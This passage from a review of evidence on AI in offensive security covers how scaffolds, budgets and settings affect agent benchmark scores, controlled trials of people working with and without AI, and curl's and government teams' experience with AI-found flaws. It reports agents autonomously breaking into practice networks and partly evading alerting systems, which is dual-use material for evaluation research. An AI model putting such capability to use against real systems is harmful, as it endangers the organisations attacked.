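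*Cochise* (2026) reports that in one line of penetration-testing research, simpler scaffolds with better models gradually replaced complex early ones. It raises the possibility that specialized security scaffolds are only a temporary remedy for weak models, but notes that even then a scaffold can log an agent's actions and block dangerous ones. A testing firm would need those functions to keep an agent within the rules of engagement, even if they did not raise its score.

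More tools can make an agent worse. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case at the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. But Tang and colleagues' contest showed that a scaffold that is too simple for the task can also hurt an agent's performance.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues make the much stronger claim that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. On one programming benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard scaffold, while moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points. On another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in a scaffold built for programming and 34% in a general one.

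They also say that a crossed experiment would refute them if changing the model moved scores more, on average, than changing the scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has since reported such a result, from three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The model explained 2.7% of the variance in scores and the scaffold 0.3%. The choice of task explained 32%, and most of the rest came from interactions and luck.

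The results most likely conflict because the experiments used different kinds of scaffolds. The 34-point gap came from using a general scaffold for a specialised job, whereas the three scaffolds in the crossed experiment were all made for programming. A bad scaffold can greatly lower a good model's score, but the choice among several decent ones may hardly affect it.

The choice of scaffold can still affect cost. One of the models, Kimi K3, used half as much text per solved task in one scaffold as in another. In the Alias Robotics experiment, Codex matched Claude Code's score at a third of the cost.

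### Model settings

In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025) varied three of the model's own settings while using one multi-agent scaffold on CTFTiny, a set of 50 puzzles. The settings were temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, top-p, which restricts that choice to the likelier words, and the maximum length of each answer.

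Claude 4 Sonnet solved 38 puzzles with the default settings and 32 to 34 with most lower values of top-p. It also did worse with lower temperatures and with shorter or longer answers. Shao and colleagues suggest that randomness helps a strong model explore.

That may be true, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. All three series of tests include the default combination, so the three peaks of 38 are the same result. If Claude was lucky with the default settings, all three settings would falsely appear to matter, and a gap of about five puzzles between single attempts could easily be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for GPT-4.1's fall from 20 puzzles to ten when it could write longer answers.

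These effects are small compared with the differences between models. In the same scaffold with default settings, the seven models solved between 4 and 38 puzzles.

### Computing budgets

Testers usually measure an agent's budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives limits of 2.5 million tokens for easier CTFs, 50 million for harder ones and 100 million for simulated networks. On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million.

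AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raises success rates on its tasks by about the same amount. Opus 4.6 gains almost two steps per doubling. If that rate continued, its average run would need about 380 times as many tokens to complete the remaining 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with the same 100 million tokens. A larger budget can partly make up for a weaker model, but this soon becomes expensive.

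According to The Decoder, AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones do, so a test with a small computing budget understates the progress between generations. In the scaffold illustration, by contrast, the old model gained more. Extra computing helped most where an agent could check its own work, for example by running an exploit, and hardly at all where it got no feedback. An agent that writes a client's risk assessment gets no such feedback, so a bigger budget may do little for that part of the job.

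A spending limit can change how models from different companies compare. On the enlarged set of 920 flaws in *CyberGym-E2E*, with $10 and 90 minutes per task, GPT-5.4 found and repaired a flaw 65.9% of the time, compared with 37.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus costs much more per token, and without the $10 limit it reached 62.6%. Most of the 28-point gap therefore came from the price, but nobody reported GPT-5.4's result without the limit, so the two models may not be equally good.

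The right spending limit depends on the purpose. A firm that plans to scan thousands of programs may have only $10 for each. But $10 buys only ten minutes of a professional's work at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used, so a firm with one important program to test would be foolish to stop at $10.

Raising the cost limit from $5 to $10 barely changed the score of the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from 10.4% to 10.6%. Its total rose to 15.4% when the agent got a second attempt at the tasks it had failed, with a summary of its first attempt and an explanation of why it had failed. The same help raised the score of Opus 4.5, which had no cost limit, from 34.1% to 41.2%, so a published score of 41.2% would include the effect of a retry and a hint.

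Time limits also differ so much between benchmarks that their scores are hard to compare. *AgentCyberRange* stops an agent after two hours, while *SWE-Test* (2026), a test of finding software flaws, allows 24 hours.

### Testing the model or the product

One view is that testers should run every model in the same simple scaffold, so that a better scaffold cannot explain a higher score. Anyone can repeat the test, and researchers can track progress from one model to the next. AISI has kept a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens when estimating how long a task models can complete, measured by the time an expert would need. In February 2026, it reported that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. If the limit had risen over time, the extra computing could have explained part of that trend.

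The opposing view is that nobody works with a bare model. A penetration tester buys a product with tools, memory and instructions, and wants to know how well it all works together. A standard scaffold may also suit one company's models better than another's. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept a common scaffold as one valid way to compare models, but note that the ranking holds only for that scaffold. In the extreme, a test using a scaffold that keeps only the last three exchanges, as Cybench's original one did, mostly measures how well a model works without the earlier ones.

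*AgentCyberRange* tested four of its six models only in their own company's scaffold, so a reader cannot tell whether a good result for those four came from the model or the scaffold. These results also go out of date whenever the company changes its model or scaffold.

To find out whether AI helps professionals, it is better to test the product that customers get, with the same limits and refusals, than the bare model. The bare model's score is more useful for planning ahead, for example if a firm must decide whether to keep its own scaffold when the next model arrives.

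*ExploitBench* (2026) reports separate results for a model with a uniform, minimal scaffold, with automatic coaching added during the run, and with the model developer's own tool. The coaching includes, for example, a reminder after 75% of the allotted turns to concentrate on the best goal still within reach. The differences between the results measure what the coaching and the tool contribute.

Full crossed designs are rare partly because they are expensive. Running alias2-mini once through five scaffolds on 33 puzzles cost about $9,800. Doing this five times for each of three similarly priced models would cost about $147,000. Hardy and colleagues' method can reduce the expense by showing which repetitions add the most information. They estimate that a balanced selection of tasks from nine general benchmarks would produce a ranking about as reliable as the full set would, for $19,000 instead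 of $47,000.

### What a report should disclose

A reader can make sense of a score without a crossed experiment if the testers publish enough about how they got it:

- **Model:** the exact version and its reasoning setting. Hardy and colleagues treat GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning effort as two different models.
- **Scaffold:** the version, the tools and preferably the code, with a note of any tuning on the benchmark's own tasks.
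- **Prompts:** the full text, including hints and any rules against cheating, since such rules can change how agents behave.
- **Budget:** the limits on tokens, money, steps and time, and how many runs reached them. More than half of Opus 4.5's runs in *CyberGym-E2E* ended at the $10 limit.
- **Attempts:** how many tries each task allowed, how they counted towards the score, and how much the results varied between complete runs.
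- **Human help:** a log of everything a person did between the start of a run and its end.

The log should record the time, the person's exact words or actions, and what the agent had achieved by then. It should also separate repairs to the equipment from advice about the task. For an agent attacking a practice copy of the water company's website, it might look like this:

| Time | What the person did | Type of help |
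|---|---|---|
| 0:40 | Restarted the website after a crash | Repair |
| 2:15 | Told the agent to stop guessing passwords | Redirection |
| 3:05 | Named the page that contains the flaw | Expert hint |

With such a log, testers can publish two scores. If an agent broke into 32 of 40 practice machines but needed redirection or a hint on five of them, its scores would be 32 with help and 27 without. A restart that gave the agent no information would not lower the second score.

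The log also shows how much of an expert's time the help took. Five hints at two minutes each take ten minutes. But if the expert had to watch each of the 40 runs for an hour to know when to step in, the agent needed 40 hours of supervision.

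## Controlled trials of people working with and without AI

Researchers can measure what people gain from AI by running a randomised controlled trial, whereas a log of human help shows what an agent needs from people. A trial assigns access to AI by chance, so the two groups should be about equally skilled and motivated, unlike the teams in Hack The Box's contests, which chose for themselves whether to use AI.

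### RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute

AISI commissioned the think tank RAND to find out how much AI helps people with limited hacking skills carry out attacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The trial set 157 people three attack chains, each covering an attack from start to finish. Some participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

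AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without it, and when nearly everyone fails, a trial can miss a real benefit. Suppose a chain has five stages and AI raises a person's chance of getting through each one from 50% to 60%. The chance of finishing the chain rises from 3% to 8%. With 40 people in each group, about three would finish with AI and one without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

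On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. These estimates are also very uncertain. If half of the 157 participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. With groups that small, a rise from, say, 30% to 48% is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of almost 40 points. The researchers would have needed about 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% as reliably would take about 1,600 people per group. So the trial doesn't establish that AI was useless to either group or that novices gained more.

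Novices gained the most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people enough basic skill and motivation to keep going. A working penetration tester already has both, except perhaps when a client uses an unfamiliar technology.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both comparisons leave out everyone who failed. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish, the finishers in the two groups may have differed in skill, even though participants were randomly assigned.

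The models also refused requests from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people needed at least three follow-up messages.

### The same challenges with Claude Code

RAND then gave the challenges to the coding agent Claude Code, running the newer models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The trial's participants had eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process hung.

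That is a huge change in less than a year, but the two studies cannot show what caused it:

| | Participants using a chatbot | Researchers running Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 models | Almost nobody finished the harder chains | No result |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | No result | Solved every challenge |

The model, the interface and the people all changed in the rerun. Opus 4.1 might also have solved the challenges if it could have run its own commands, or Opus 4.6 might have talked a novice through them in a chat window. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges, which is plausible given how little they did themselves, but no novice took part in the rerun.

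One model also used progress that a different model had made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a warning that an agent could quickly and cheaply exploit a break-in that has been only partly repaired. The time and cost of that run therefore partly reflect the earlier model's work.

### Players and agents with the same models

The university contest run by Tang and colleagues helps with one of the missing comparisons, because players and agents had the same models. The researchers gave 41 contestants a chat assistant that offered Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5, and ran four agents on those models. The best agent using Opus 4.1, a model also used in RAND's trial, would have placed fifth among the human teams. So a 2025 model directing its own work could do better than most teams that had a chatbot available. The strongest agent scored 4,900 points with Sonnet 4.5 but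 1,100 with Haiku 3.5, so the choice of model mattered too.

The comparison is imperfect because the agents had three attempts at each puzzle and only some of the contestants joined the study. The contest also had no group working without AI, so it cannot measure how much AI helped people. Its main value is a record of 2,299 chat messages that shows how people used the assistant.

Before the contest, 61% of the players expected to refine solutions with the AI, but players most often pasted in the whole puzzle with an instruction such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, the typical player returned the command's output 23 seconds later, and players rejected fewer than 1% of these suggestions. For much of the contest, people were copying text between a chat window and a computer, which a scaffold does automatically.

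Some players contributed more. One strong team told the assistant that a delay in a server's replies looked deliberate, which pointed it towards a solution. Weaker players tended to give it little information and then follow a wrong idea for a long time. Others repeatedly asked it to solve the same puzzle, hoping one of its answers would work.

Players with more AI expertise succeeded in 62% of their tasks with the assistant, compared with 27% for those with less. Tang and colleagues attribute much of this to better prompts. But they measured AI expertise by how many security challenges a player had already solved with AI, so the experts also had more practice at security challenges. The evidence that prompting affects refusals is more specific, since 91% of the errors caused by the models' safety restrictions occurred in the logs of AI novices, some of whom had phrased their requests very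 bluntly. People in RAND's trial might have met fewer refusals if they had known how to phrase their requests.

After the contest, 44% of the participants still planned to use AI for security work. The rest were reluctant, mostly because of its errors.

### Reverse engineers with and without AI

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, a paper from a 2026 security conference, Basque, Doria and colleagues first surveyed 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering. About 68% said the models were occasionally beneficial, 25% found them highly advantageous and 7% unhelpful. The most common use, reported by 64%, was summarising a function (a small named piece of a program). Only 17% used AI to look for vulnerabilities. The survey left out people who had never tried AI, and 43% of the respondents were students.

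24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts each analysed two programs of about 450 lines. One imitated a server and the other an encrypted file manager. Each participant could use AI on one of the programs, chosen at random. Participants read the code in IDA Pro, a standard tool for this work, but could not run it. They then explained in writing how someone could get the flag, and two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8. The sessions lasted 109 hours in total.

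The main measure was the score divided by the minutes spent. Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, a 98% improvement when calculated from the unrounded figures. With AI, their rate was not significantly different from the experts'. The experts improved slightly, but not significantly.

A rate can be misleading, however, because someone who earns two points and stops after ten minutes has a higher rate (0.20 points per minute) than someone who earns all eight in an hour (0.13). Over the whole experiment, novices averaged about 3.1 points out of 8 and experts 4.8. A novice who understands part of a program as quickly as an expert may still be unable to tell a client what is wrong with it.

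The baseline is also somewhat uncertain, because one passage in the paper gives the novices' rate without AI as 0.06, which would make the gain far smaller than 98%. The scores beside it match the averages for all the write-ups, with and without AI, so the 0.06 is probably an average of both conditions and the 98% gain is probably right.

Basque and colleagues could have missed a modest benefit to experts. Each person worked both with and without AI, but the researchers used statistical tests meant for separate groups of people. Those tests don't account for the same person producing both results, which makes a small improvement harder to detect.

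The experts' overall result also combined gains and losses. With AI, they recognised some standard algorithms, such as common ways of encoding or compressing data, up to 2.4 times as fast, but they were more than 300% slower on two functions that contained custom code. A reverse engineer who analyses malware needs the most help with the custom parts, because the standard ones have public documentation.

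The most serious harm came from false leads. Three participants reported a nonexistent memory flaw that the AI had suggested. They spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions involved. People who used the vulnerability-finding feature also tended to understand the programs less well, though some may have turned to it because they were already stuck.

These inventions were rare. The paper found at least one misunderstanding in 20 of the 96 write-ups, but ten of those came from people working without AI, and only the three cases of the non-existent flaw were inventions that participants took from the AI. EURECOM, a French research institute that took part, claims in a summary that AI suggestions led participants to pursue false hypotheses in about 20% of sessions, which the paper does not support.

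Experts and their AI together also added more notes to each program, with an average of 84 names, comments and other labels, compared with 54 for experts without AI. The notes people wrote themselves were associated with better understanding, but those the AI wrote were not. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces an analyst to decide what the code does. The association may also arise because analysts who already understand the code find it easier to name things.

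Their advice to use AI early is tentative for the same reason. People who asked all their questions on their first visit to a function averaged 0.13 points per minute, compared with 0.08 for everyone who had AI, but stronger analysts may have needed fewer visits.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

Microsoft has run several trials of its own security products. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) gave half of their participants an AI assistant for tasks such as summarising an incident and analysing a script. Newcomers to the job were 26% faster and 44% more accurate with it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*. Experienced analysts were 22% faster and 7% more accurate, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft Copilot for Security Increases the Efficacy of Security*.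 In Microsoft's own summary, between 85% and 93% of the experienced participants agreed with statements that the assistant made them more productive, reduced their effort or improved their work, but those answers would have been a poor guide to how much their accuracy improved.

Later trials tested people who manage computers and accounts. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) reports 35% better accuracy and 30% less time with Copilot. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) reports gains of 48% in accuracy and 43% in speed with an agent that helps set the rules for who may log in.

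The best documented of these trials, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), tested an agent that sorts emails reported by employees as possible phishing, meaning messages that try to trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware. Most such reports are false alarms. With the agent, analysts identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and the F1 score of their verdicts, which combines precision and recall, was up to 77% higher.

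The 167 participants were professional analysts from outside Microsoft. Each judged 25 emails, drawn from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. Pay ranged from $35 to $85 for people who made an honest effort, depending on speed and accuracy. Chance assigned each analyst to one of three groups:

- **Control (52 people):** the emails came in random order, with no AI.
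- **Aware (56 people):** the emails that the agent considered malicious came first, with its verdicts and reasons.
- **Blind (59 people):** the emails came in the agent's order, but nobody mentioned AI.

The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly. To see how analysts would react to mistakes, Bono reversed its verdicts on two emails in each queue, clearing one malicious email and flagging one harmless one.

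All three groups judged all 25 emails, but the 6.5 figure describes a different way of working, in which the agent closes every report it considers harmless and analysts read only the rest. Bono calculated what would have happened under that arrangement from the analysts' times and verdicts on the flagged emails. The measure was

$$\text{malicious emails found per minute} = \frac{\text{share of the queue that is malicious} \times \text{share of those caught}}{\text{average minutes per email}}$$

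By the published averages, the control group would find one malicious email about every 25 minutes in ordinary mail, where 12% of reports are malicious. If a perfect agent removed all the harmless reports, the malicious share would rise from 12% to 100%, more than eightfold. Analysts took longer over each malicious email, so the overall gain was 6.5-fold. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the filtering and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations, based on a comparison of the Aware and Blind groups.

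Assuming a perfect filter is optimistic. The agent correctly judged all 11 malicious emails, but its true recall could still be as low as 72%, and in Microsoft's own larger tests its precision and recall were close to 80%. With those rates and 12% malicious mail, the gain is 5.0, which is still large and is the fairest figure to quote. If 20% of the mail is malicious, the gain falls to 3.1 because there is less harmless mail to remove.

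What the analysts themselves contribute is less clear. The results allow a comparison with the agent working alone, which the paper does not make:

| | Analysts alone | Agent alone | Analysts checking what the agent flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect agent: precision | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Perfect agent: recall | 79% | 100% | 88% |
| 80% agent: precision | 42% | 80% | 88% |
| 80% agent: recall | 79% | 80% | 70% |

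With a perfect agent, the analysts could only make the results worse, and they wrongly dismissed 12% of the malicious emails. With the 80% agent, they removed some false alarms but also dismissed ten of every 80 malicious emails it had correctly flagged. The F1 score was 0.80 for that agent alone and 0.77 with analysts. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the analysts' checks improved the overall result.

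In the realistic case, Bono concludes that the higher productivity did not reduce protection, because the change in recall was not statistically significant. But after adjustment for the analysts' experience, recall was an estimated four percentage points lower, and the raw averages differ by nine. Bono had asked whether recall would stay within a narrow range, such as three points either way. An estimated four-point loss with a wide margin of error doesn't show that recall stayed within that range.

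When analysts did see the malicious emails that carried a false "harmless" verdict, the Aware group missed 46% of them, compared with 17% in the control group. Bono argues that there is little point in having people read what the agent has cleared, but the Aware group still caught 54% of those emails. For every 100 malicious emails, an 80% agent misses 20, and users who read everything would catch about 11 of those. That would raise recall from 70% to about 81%, but it would use up almost all the time saved. A team that cannot read all its mail anyway may sensibly accept 70%.

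When both groups read the whole queue, the Aware group took 50.5 minutes and the control group 56.9. That 11% reduction could easily be due to chance, but the Aware group recognised many more of the harmless emails, 86% compared with 65%. This comparison is the closest the trial comes to measuring what the agent's advice and ordering add to the same work, and most of the headline gain is absent from it.

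Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, criticises the company's first trial because a vendor was evaluating its own product and nobody independent had repeated the work. The same criticism applies here. But Bono also published the unfavourable results, which were needed for the comparison with the agent alone.

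### What can go wrong in a trial

Even a careful trial can be hard to interpret if the AI model changes partway through. In interviews by Paskov and colleagues, one expert on a cybersecurity study said that a model began refusing many more requests while the team was preparing the experiment, although its name had not changed. If that happens during a trial, early and late participants get different tools. A five-month trial like RAND's is more at risk of this than an afternoon's experiment. The interviewees propose that AI companies guarantee researchers a fixed version.

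People in the control group may use AI anyway. Suppose AI raises the completion rate from 40% to 60%, but a quarter of the control group uses it. The control group's rate becomes 45%, and the measured gain shrinks from 20 percentage points to 15. Some researchers issue locked-down laptops to prevent this, or let participants admit to using AI afterwards without penalty so that their results can be excluded. Keeping AI out of the control group will get harder as it becomes part of search engines and ordinary software.

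Designing realistic tasks is also difficult. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study was unsure whether its practice networks resembled real ones, and said that if they didn't, nobody should care about the measured uplift. Another interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route of attack doesn't rule out uplift on others.

Participants may also need practice with AI. One expert thought that a complete beginner might gain almost nothing from it at first and a good deal after six months. In security, skilled AI users did better in the contest run by Tang and colleagues, but Basque and colleagues found no link between experience with AI and performance. The results probably differ because the reverse engineers in the second study mostly clicked on requests that the researchers had written, while contest players had to write their own.

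It is also nearly impossible to hide from people that they are using a chatbot, and their expectations of it may make them work harder or relax. Bono's Blind group was a good partial solution because it received the agent's sorting without knowing an agent existed.

Recruiting enough people is expensive. The 16 studies the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants in total, half the number needed in the 18-point example from RAND's trial. Researchers can get a more precise estimate from a small group by having everyone work both with and without AI. Suppose professionals' scores typically differ by 20 points from person to person, while one person's scores vary by eight points from task to task. If 40 people are split into two groups, one with AI and one without, the typical error in the estimated gain is about seven points. If all 40 do one task with AI and one without, and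 the analysis compares each person's two scores, the error is about two points.

*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) sets out a trial in which each participant repairs two flawed programs by hand and two with AI, with 30 minutes allowed for each. They are not told the type or location of the flaw. Participants can use the web in both conditions, which is realistic but makes it easier to break the rules by consulting a chatbot during the repairs by hand.

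### Why the results disagree

The trials agree better on who benefits than on how much:

| Trial and measure | Less experienced people | More experienced people |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues: completing the easiest chain | +18 points | +5 points |
| Basque and colleagues: understanding per minute | +98% | No significant change |
| Edelman and colleagues: accuracy | +44% | +7% |
| Edelman and colleagues: speed | 26% faster | 22% faster |

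Beginners gained more than experts in every row, though only slightly more in the last. No single row is strong evidence. RAND's figures could be due to chance, and a statistically significant gain for one group and a non-significant gain for another don't prove that the two gains differ. Percentage gains also look larger for people who start with low scores. A beginner who improves from 50% to 72% has gained 44%, while an expert who improves from 80% to 86% has gained about 7%. Still, three teams with different tasks and different interests found the same pattern, so it is probably real for the assistants of 2023 to 2025.

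A manager of experienced testers should expect a smaller gain from AI than a trial of students shows. EURECOM cites a similar result outside security. The research organisation METR found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025.

The size of the gain depends heavily on what the researchers counted. In Microsoft's phishing trial, the gain is a factor of 6.5 if analysts skip the mail that a perfect agent has cleared, and an 11% saving of time if they read everything. RAND counted only complete attacks, so a participant who completed every stage but the last counted as a failure. Giving credit for each stage could have shown a benefit for the same people using the same AI.

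The products also differed. Microsoft's agent repeated one narrow task on a type of email it was built to handle, while RAND's participants had general chatbots and had to work out for themselves what to ask. The two would probably have given different results even if Microsoft had no stake in the outcome.

### From chatbots to agents

RAND's finding of little uplift is already out of date for the tasks RAND used. Novices almost never finished the harder chains with a chatbot, but they could now give those chains to an agent that solves them in under an hour. If novices can install the agent and restart it when it hangs, their uplift on those chains would be close to the maximum.

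The evidence on reverse engineering is also dated, some parts more than others. Participants used models such as GPT-4o, and the built-in features sent the model one function at a time, so it could easily flag a flaw that code elsewhere in the program made impossible. A current agent can read the whole program and run it to check whether a flaw is real. GPT-6 Astra has found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, so the advice not to use AI for finding vulnerabilities no longer holds in general. But analysts still lose time when they follow a false lead.

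Misplaced trust is likely to last longer because it depends on people as well as models, but better agents should make it less harmful. If analysts overlook 46% of the malicious emails that an agent wrongly clears, about nine in every 100 malicious emails go undetected when the agent wrongly clears 20, and about one when it wrongly clears two. However, people may check less carefully when an agent is almost always right.

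None of these trials gave experienced penetration testers and reverse engineers a general agent from 2026, so the main result for them is still missing. They gained little from chat assistants, partly because they already knew what the assistants could tell them. An agent can take over hours of work that they already know how to do. Experts could therefore gain much more from agents than they did from chat assistants, or they could spend most of the time saved supervising the agent and checking its work.

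A testing firm could find out whether an AI agent helps its testers by randomly assigning jobs, rather than people. For each new client, a coin toss would decide whether the testers use the agent or the tools they used last year. The firm would then count confirmed flaws and total hours, including time spent on false reports. Practice machines would be unsuitable because, if the agent can break into all of them without help, the trial would measure only whether the testers were willing to let it work without interfering.

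## Records and surveys from security teams and software maintainers

Until a testing firm runs such a trial, the closest evidence comes from people who already use AI at work and publish what happened. Researchers can check benchmark scores against these records, but most of the records omit staff time, which a manager needs to judge whether AI helped.

### Which records count

A flaw that maintainers have confirmed is better evidence than one that an agent has only reported, and a flaw they have fixed in a release is better evidence than either. Maintainers know the code, and they have little reason to confirm a doubtful report because each confirmation leaves them with a fix to write. Bounties are also useful evidence, though the offer of money attracts speculative reports.

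Companies seldom publish the reports they rejected, but nobody can calculate precision without them. Records of hours worked are even rarer. Without those records, nobody could tell that a team had become less productive if it found twice as many flaws but worked three times as many hours.

Maintainers can confirm a vulnerability and later change their minds. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in an estimated thirty billion installations. *Daniel's week* for April 18, 2026 describes how he confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then decided that it was just a bug. Anyone counting confirmed vulnerabilities to measure an AI tool's success would have had to correct the count after such a reversal.

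### AISI's search of its own cloud

For AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the institute's staff spent two weeks attacking a copy of their own research platform. The copy had the same defences as the original but no real users or data. They assumed that an intruder already had an ordinary researcher's access to one machine and wanted to reach other researchers' files. They used AI in three ways:

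- **Reading the source code:** a commercial coding agent reviewed the code for security problems.
- **Autonomous probing:** an agent with a researcher's access tried to reach forbidden data without help.
- **Working with a person:** a security researcher directed a coding agent, approved each action and followed the best leads by hand.

The first method took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", but it ended up taking the most staff time. Many of the reported problems were impossible to exploit or less serious than the model's ratings suggested. Some were deliberate design choices, and protections elsewhere in the code already dealt with others. Only the most experienced engineers, whose time is the most expensive, could sort the important reports from the rest.

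Both of the other methods found a serious weakness that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data by combining five steps. One model found the route using less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 in total. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Their opinion is informed, but the team did not give a human tester the same two weeks and access, so there is no result without AI to compare.

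Readers can conclude that AI found something worth repairing, but AISI does not publish the number of findings, false alarms or staff hours, so they cannot calculate what share of the findings were real flaws or the full cost per flaw. AISI also does not name the models.

The exercise provides some evidence on stealth, which AISI's simulated networks could not test well. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials.

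### Nine government organisations and 407 findings

The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran a larger exercise with AISI and the NCSC, which it describes in *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Staff from nine organisations met weekly for a month and used AI to scan the government's public code. They reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding.

The £32 excludes the cost of staff time. If an engineer needed an hour to check each of the 407 findings, the checking alone would take about ten working weeks. The Centre doesn't say how many hours its staff spent, how many findings were new, how many were serious, or how many staff have fixed. It says only that they have fixed all the critical ones. Other protections already covered some of the findings.

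At least one of the critical flaws was worth finding. A public service's code ran an automatic process when someone commented on a proposed change, and a stranger could write a comment that made this process run their own code. This might have exposed the project's passwords and let the stranger alter the software. The Centre found no sign that anyone had exploited this flaw or any of the others.

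The teams tried to control noise in different ways. One passed each project through six AI stages that checked one another's conclusions, and a person then checked every line of the result. A later stage once downgraded a finding after identifying a backup mechanism, the sort of protection that AISI's code reviewer kept missing. Another team ran ordinary scanners first and gave their results to a model as leads. This team could have estimated fairly well what the model added by counting how many of the real flaws the scanners had already flagged, but the Centre does not report that count.

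The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concludes that process design matters more than the choice of model, and that many leading and near-leading models scan code about equally well. It publishes no results by model, so this is the participants' impression, though AISI's research supports it. The participants also found that the best results still depended heavily on experts, who broke the problem down and supplied context the models lacked.

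### curl's two floods

Open-source projects publish more of their failures, and curl publishes an unusual amount. Its bug bounty programme closed in late 2025 after seven years, 81 discoveries and more than $90,000 in rewards, according to AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools. The small team could no longer cope with the number of poor AI-generated reports. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for December 27, 2025 records nine reports in one week, including one confirmed vulnerability and some others that took a long time to disprove.

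AI was already useful to the curl project in the same period. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* that analyses with AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. These were specialised tools for examining code, whereas many of the poor reports came from people who had not checked a model's output. An average over both groups would therefore have misrepresented the results of each.

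The reports in the second flood were good. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Stenberg showing that by May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The share the team confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to about 15%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Stenberg says invented flaws have practically disappeared since the spring.

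Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were guessing for money, but better models probably explain more of the improvement. daily.dev also mentions a poll on the social network Mastodon in which dozens of projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend. The poll shows that other maintainers noticed a change, but not how large it was.

Better reports gave the maintainers more work, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose it takes half an hour to reject a worthless report, two hours to fix an ordinary bug, and eight hours to repair a vulnerability and publish the details. A hundred worthless reports take 50 hours. If 15 of the hundred describe vulnerabilities, 43 describe ordinary bugs (roughly curl's shares in 2026), and the rest are worthless, they take 227 hours. That is more than four times as much work, though it improves the software.

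Stenberg was working longer hours than ever, and his wife raised concerns about it for the first time. In late October, curl began asking people to report minor and moderate vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Criminals can also read about those flaws earlier, but Stenberg accepts that risk because the team could not keep up otherwise.

Curl's users have received more fixes. The project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, as many as its bounty programme had produced in seven years. The release planned for 14 October fixed 22 of them. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) considered one of these significant enough to bring the release date forward.

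### Forty-five reports from Anthropic

On 5 November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, lists the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

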